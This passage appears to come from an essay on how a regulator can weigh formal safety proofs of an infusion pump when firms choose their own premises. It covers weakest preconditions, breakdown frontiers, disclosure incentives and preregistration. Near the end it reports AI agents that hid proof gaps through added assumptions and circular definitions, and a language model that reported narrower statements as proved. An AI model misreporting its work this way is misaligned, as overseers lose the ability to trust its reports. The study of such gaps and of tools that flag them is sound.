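3. Update both the probability that the premise is true and the probability that the pump is safe if it is false.
4. Change the estimates from step 2 and see whether the decision changes.

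Suppose the regulator decides that A1 was a feasible alternative. A firm that trusts its sensor may offer A2 because it sees no need for a weaker premise. A worried firm may offer A2 because nothing weaker worked. The regulator makes these estimates:

| Kind of pump | Probability before the choice | Chance that its firm offers A2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor within 1% | 0.90 | 50% | 0.450 |
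| Sensor worse than 1%, limit respected | 0.05 | 30% | 0.015 |
| Sensor worse than 1%, limit exceeded | 0.05 | 90% | 0.045 |

The products add up to 0.510. The probability of A2 is now 0.450/0.510, or about 0.88, and the chance that the pump is safe if A2 is false is 0.015/0.060, or 0.25. The central formula gives

P(S|c) = 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.91.

The content rule gave 0.95. The worst-case rule gave 0.90, which isn't a safe lower limit because the rule left the sensor estimate unchanged. A regulator that updated the sensor's probability and then assumed the worst about the software would get 0.88.

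Suppose the regulator approves pumps when P(S) is at least 0.90. Changing the 30% to anything between 10% and 90% keeps P(S) between 0.91 and 0.92. Raising the 90% to 100% leaves it just above 0.90. But if firms with good sensors offer A2 only 30% of the time, P(S) is 0.86. The decision changes if that rate falls below about 43%, so this is the figure the regulator should investigate, perhaps by checking what firms with good sensors offered in the past.

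It may be cheaper to test the sensor, since the firm's choice matters little once the regulator has checked the premise almost completely.

### The weakest premise that suffices

The regulator can also ask the firm for information that leaves less to guess. Most directly, it can ask for the weakest premise from which S follows.

Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, makes this idea precise by defining the weakest precondition of a program for a desired result. It is true of exactly those starting states from which the program is guaranteed to finish with that result. Earlier methods used sufficient conditions, while Dijkstra's are also necessary. If the program just sets a variable to the value of some expression, the weakest precondition is the desired result with the variable replaced by that expression. For example, setting m to x makes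 m the larger of x and y only if x ≥ y.

Suppose the pump's dose limit is 100 mL. The software stops the motor when the sensor reads 90 mL, and up to 2 mL more may flow afterwards. If the sensor reads low by a fraction e, the final dose can be as high as 90/(1 − e) + 2. Putting this into "the dose is at most 100 mL" gives

90/(1 − e) + 2 ≤ 100, so e ≤ 8/98, or about 8.2%.

The firm needs to assume that the sensor never reads more than 8.2% low. It can read high by any amount, because that only makes the pump stop early. Another firm's pump stops at a reading of 97 mL and tolerates a sensor that reads at most 1.0% low. Both firms can prove S from A2, but neither can from A1, so a regulator that sees only A2 can't tell the two pumps apart.

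Finding a weakest premise can take a lot of work. Dijkstra says a program with a loop requires what he regards as "invention", because somebody has to find a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. The firm may be able to offer only the weakest premise it found. The regulator can then ask for a counterexample just outside that premise, such as a treatment in which the sensor reads 8.3% low and the patient gets more than 100 mL.

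A firm could also comply with the request without revealing anything. The weakest premise that implies S is S itself, so a firm could truthfully answer "the pump never exceeds the dose limit". To prevent this, the regulator should say which measurable quantities the firm may use in the premise.

### How far the premises can fail

With several premises, there may be no single weakest set that supports the conclusion. For example, the first pump could tolerate more flow after the stop if its sensor were better. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, describe such trade-offs in economic studies. They fix a conclusion and relax the assumptions until it no longer follows. They call the boundary where this happens the breakdown frontier, and the assumptions inside it the robust region. Beyond the frontier, the evidence is inconclusive, though the conclusion may still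 be true.

For the pump that stops at 90 mL, the frontier runs through these points:

| Sensor reads low by at most | Flow after the stop can be up to |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 mL |
| 2% | 8.2 mL |
| 5% | 5.3 mL |
| 8% | 2.2 mL |
| 10% | 0 mL |

The firm's premises of 1% and 2 mL are well inside the frontier. A regulator with this table doesn't need to guess whether the firm tried 5%, because it can see that the proof would still work with that premise.

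Masten and Poirier applied the method to a study of how having been a child soldier in Uganda affected wages. The two assumptions were that chance determined who became a soldier and that each person's rank in the wage distribution would have been the same either way. Sufficiently weak conclusions still held when both assumptions failed to some extent. Some stronger conclusions were fairly robust to failures of the assumption about ranks, but not necessarily to failures of the one about chance.

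AI tools could make such boundaries easier to find. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) uses AI agents to check proofs in statistics papers. One paper called a result "a direct consequence" of a theorem, but the theorem requires a growth condition. The agents proved in Lean that this condition fails exactly when a parameter lies between 2 and about 2.58, so readers know which values need a different argument.

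Testing ten values for each premise takes 100 combinations for two premises and a million for six, so a firm has to choose which premises to vary. The regulator should make that choice itself, because the firm could produce an impressive frontier for the sensor and the motor while holding fixed the doubtful assumption that nobody tampers with the pump.

### Strong conclusions and credible assumptions

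The conclusion can also change. In *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*, Manski restates what he calls the law of decreasing credibility, that conclusions become less believable as their assumptions get stronger. Elsewhere, he explains that researchers face a dilemma because stronger assumptions also yield stronger conclusions, and strong enough assumptions can even yield certainty.

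When one premise implies another, the law follows from probability theory, so A2 can't be more probable than A1 for the same pump, whatever the regulator infers from the firm's choice. But one firm's A2 may be more credible than another firm's A1.

The regulator can ask for two guarantees instead of relying on one point in this trade-off. If A2 holds, the pump that stops at 97 mL delivers at most 100 mL. If only A1 holds, the dose may be higher but stays below 110 mL. If the probability of A2 is 0.90 and that of A1 is 0.99, the regulator can be at least 90% confident in the lower limit and at least 99% confident in the higher one. The 110 mL guarantee may be more useful if that dose is unlikely to hurt anyone. The firm has to do another proof to provide it. A doctor should set the limit, because the firm could pick one so high that the guarantee has no medical value.

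### A record of failed attempts

The regulator could ask for every premise the firm tried. As the earlier examples showed, a full record can greatly change how much weight a successful proof deserves. But asking for that record can also discourage the firm from trying premises.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found a paradox of this kind in product testing. In their model, a seller chooses not to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, so the seller might as well test. When sellers must disclose every result, buyers can believe that a silent seller hasn't tested.

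In the earlier pump calculation, P(S) was about 0.81 for a firm known to have tried A1 and failed, and 0.904 for a firm known never to have tried. If the regulator approves when P(S) is at least 0.90, a firm that must report failures is better off not looking for a proof from A1. The regulator then does not get the better proofs that some firms would have found.

*Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* reaches a similar conclusion about research that the audience can't observe. The sender does more research than he would if the audience could see how much he does, and in equilibrium he discloses everything he finds. The extra research can benefit society, so forcing disclosure can do harm. Mandatory disclosure becomes more attractive when the sender would otherwise withhold evidence.

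One remedy is for the regulator to require every firm not only to keep a record of its attempts but also to spend a fixed amount of computing time on A1 and report the outcome. This wastes effort when the sensor is known to be excellent. A firm can also get around the requirement by searching badly, doing its real search before the record begins, or hiding one important failure among many trivial ones. The regulator could guard against a bad search by specifying the proof tool and rerunning a sample of attempts.

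### Premises registered before the proof

If the firm registers its premises before it looks for a proof, it can't quietly replace them later. Medicine has used registration for years, and US law requires companies to register many clinical trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to declare which outcomes they will measure. Rosenthal also describes an economic study of an aid programme in which a registered plan ruled out analyses that could have made the effect look either positive or negative.

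Registration helps only if somebody compares the plan with the result. Rosenthal cites a review of studies covering 3,140 clinical trials, which found discrepancies in the reported use of control variables in 46% to 82% of the relevant trials.

She and Wang's software makes this comparison easy for proofs. One agent translates a theorem into Lean, and another compares the translation with the paper. The software then records a digital fingerprint of the translated statement before anyone tries to prove it, so any later change is visible.

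But a firm can search for a proof in private and then register the premise that worked. Unlike a clinical trial, which visibly starts when patients enrol, a proof search has no visible start. The regulator could create one by asking for the premises before the firm has written the software, when nobody can yet know which premises will yield a proof about it.

Early registration has a drawback, since engineers may learn while proving something that a premise needs to change. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗=RE*, used AI agents to formalise a result in quantum computing. The work uncovered and repaired two conditions in the published theorem and several errors in its intermediate bounds. A rule against changing premises would have blocked those repairs. The regulator should therefore allow changes but ask for the date, the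 old premise and the reason for each.

The extra cost to the prover does not by itself settle what the verifier should ask for. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) compares experiments that follow a registered plan with observational studies that researchers can manipulate. In that comparison, someone choosing for society as a whole may prefer the experiment even though the researcher pays for it.

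### Premises and threats fixed by the regulator

If the regulator tells every firm to assume a sensor error of at most 5% and to cover a published list of threats, no firm can search for a convenient premise. The regulator loses whatever it might have learned from the firms' choices, but it can compare their proofs directly.

The regulator then has to write the premises correctly, which is hard. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated statements from 50 papers into Lean and reviewed them, but AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The team fixed the mistakes before publication. Any mistake the regulator missed would carry over into every pump proof it received.

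A fixed list also goes out of date, and firms have little reason to cover a threat that isn't on it. A firm can also cover a listed threat but model only a weak form of it, such as tampering by an intruder who can only repeat commands that a nurse has already sent. The regulator therefore has to name the threat and specify what the intruder can do.

### A rival paid to find omissions

Firms already have some reason to examine each other's products. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, point out that a firm can get a competitor's product blocked from sale by showing that it violates a standard. Testing by the regulator crowds out testing by competitors and can even reduce firms' efforts to comply. Plambeck and Taylor find that relying on competitors works for industries with a moderate number of firms that have strong brands and high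 quality.

The regulator could pay a rival to look for threats missing from the pump's model. If 30% of pumps have a weak wireless interface and the rival finds 80% of weaknesses, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a weakness from 0.30 to 0.06/0.76, or about 0.08. If the rival finds only 20% of them, the probability falls only to about 0.26. The regulator can measure the rival's detection rate by giving it some pumps with known flaws.

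The rival needs access to the pump, which may expose trade secrets. A firm could give the rival only a simulator without the wireless interface, and then truthfully report that the rival found nothing. A rival paid for every omission will report trivial ones, but if it is paid only for demonstrated overdoses, it may ignore threats that are hard to demonstrate.

### When suspicion makes provers hide their premises

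This scrutiny could backfire. If the regulator is suspicious of A2 because it is a strong premise, the firm could redefine "dose" as the dose the sensor records. It could then prove S without any premise about the sensor, and the proof would look better although the patient would be no safer. The firm could also offer no proof and ask the regulator to rely on ordinary tests.

Lu and colleagues found premises hidden in this way, although nothing suggests that their AI agents meant to deceive anyone. Lean lets users mark an unfinished proof with a placeholder. By 29 April 2026, only one explicit placeholder remained, but 114 of the project's 283 target statements and definitions were not fully formalised. Added assumptions hid some of the gaps. In one lemma, the agents had assumed the existence of an object that they were supposed to construct. A definition can also hide a gap. An early draft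 defined one quantity as the expression that the paper said it equalled, which made the equality true by definition.

When the team restored the intended statements, the number of placeholders rose from one to ten, so anyone judging the project by that number would have thought the repair had made it worse.

A simple calculation shows when a firm would rather hide a premise. Let p be the chance that the regulator approves a pump whose firm declares the premise, and d the chance that it detects a hidden one. If it detects one, it refuses the pump and imposes a penalty worth k times the value of approval. Otherwise it approves. The firm does better to declare the premise if

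p > 1 − d(1 + k).

If the regulator detects 40% of hidden premises and imposes no penalty beyond refusing approval, it must approve more than 60% of the firms that declare their premises. Otherwise, firms do better by hiding them. With an added penalty equal to the value of approval, the threshold falls to 20%.

Better tools can raise d. Lu and colleagues added a program that flags names associated with unproved assumptions and another that flags assumptions that repeat the conclusion. When run on earlier versions of their project, the first program flagged 63 declarations in the version from 6 May and none in versions from 11 May onward, when they began using it regularly. They still needed people to read the definitions. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that finds the parts of a project whose meaning can affect a theorem. The tool cut what a person must review by 99% for a project on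 prime numbers but by only 27.3% for a cryptography project that consists largely of definitions. A detailed model of a pump and its patients might be more like the cryptography project, with many places to hide a premise.

Lenience towards declared premises is the better policy when hidden ones are hard to detect and the regulator can test the declared ones. The regulator can be lenient without overrating the probability of A2, by asking for a sensor test instead of refusing the pump. A firm with a good sensor then has little reason to hide A2. A firm that knows its sensor is bad may still hide A2, but once most firms with good sensors declare it, leaving it out becomes a warning sign.

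She and Wang's software marks a proof "verified conditionally" if it relies on an outside result as a premise, and lists each such result for a person to check. When they gave the same papers directly to the language model the software uses, the model reported some statements as proved although they were narrower than those in the papers.

The regulator has less reason to be lenient if it writes the definitions itself, because a firm then has fewer ways to hide an assumption. It also should not approve a pump just because the firm openly assumes that no intruder will ever reach the software. If nobody can test that assumption, declaring it reveals the risk without reducing it.

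Finally, the regulator shouldn't treat a firm without a proof more favourably than one with a proof from A2. Any firm can withhold a proof, so if withholding led to easier approval, firms with weak proofs would withhold them. Where proofs are voluntary, the regulator can encourage firms to submit them by requiring fewer other tests of whatever the proof covers.
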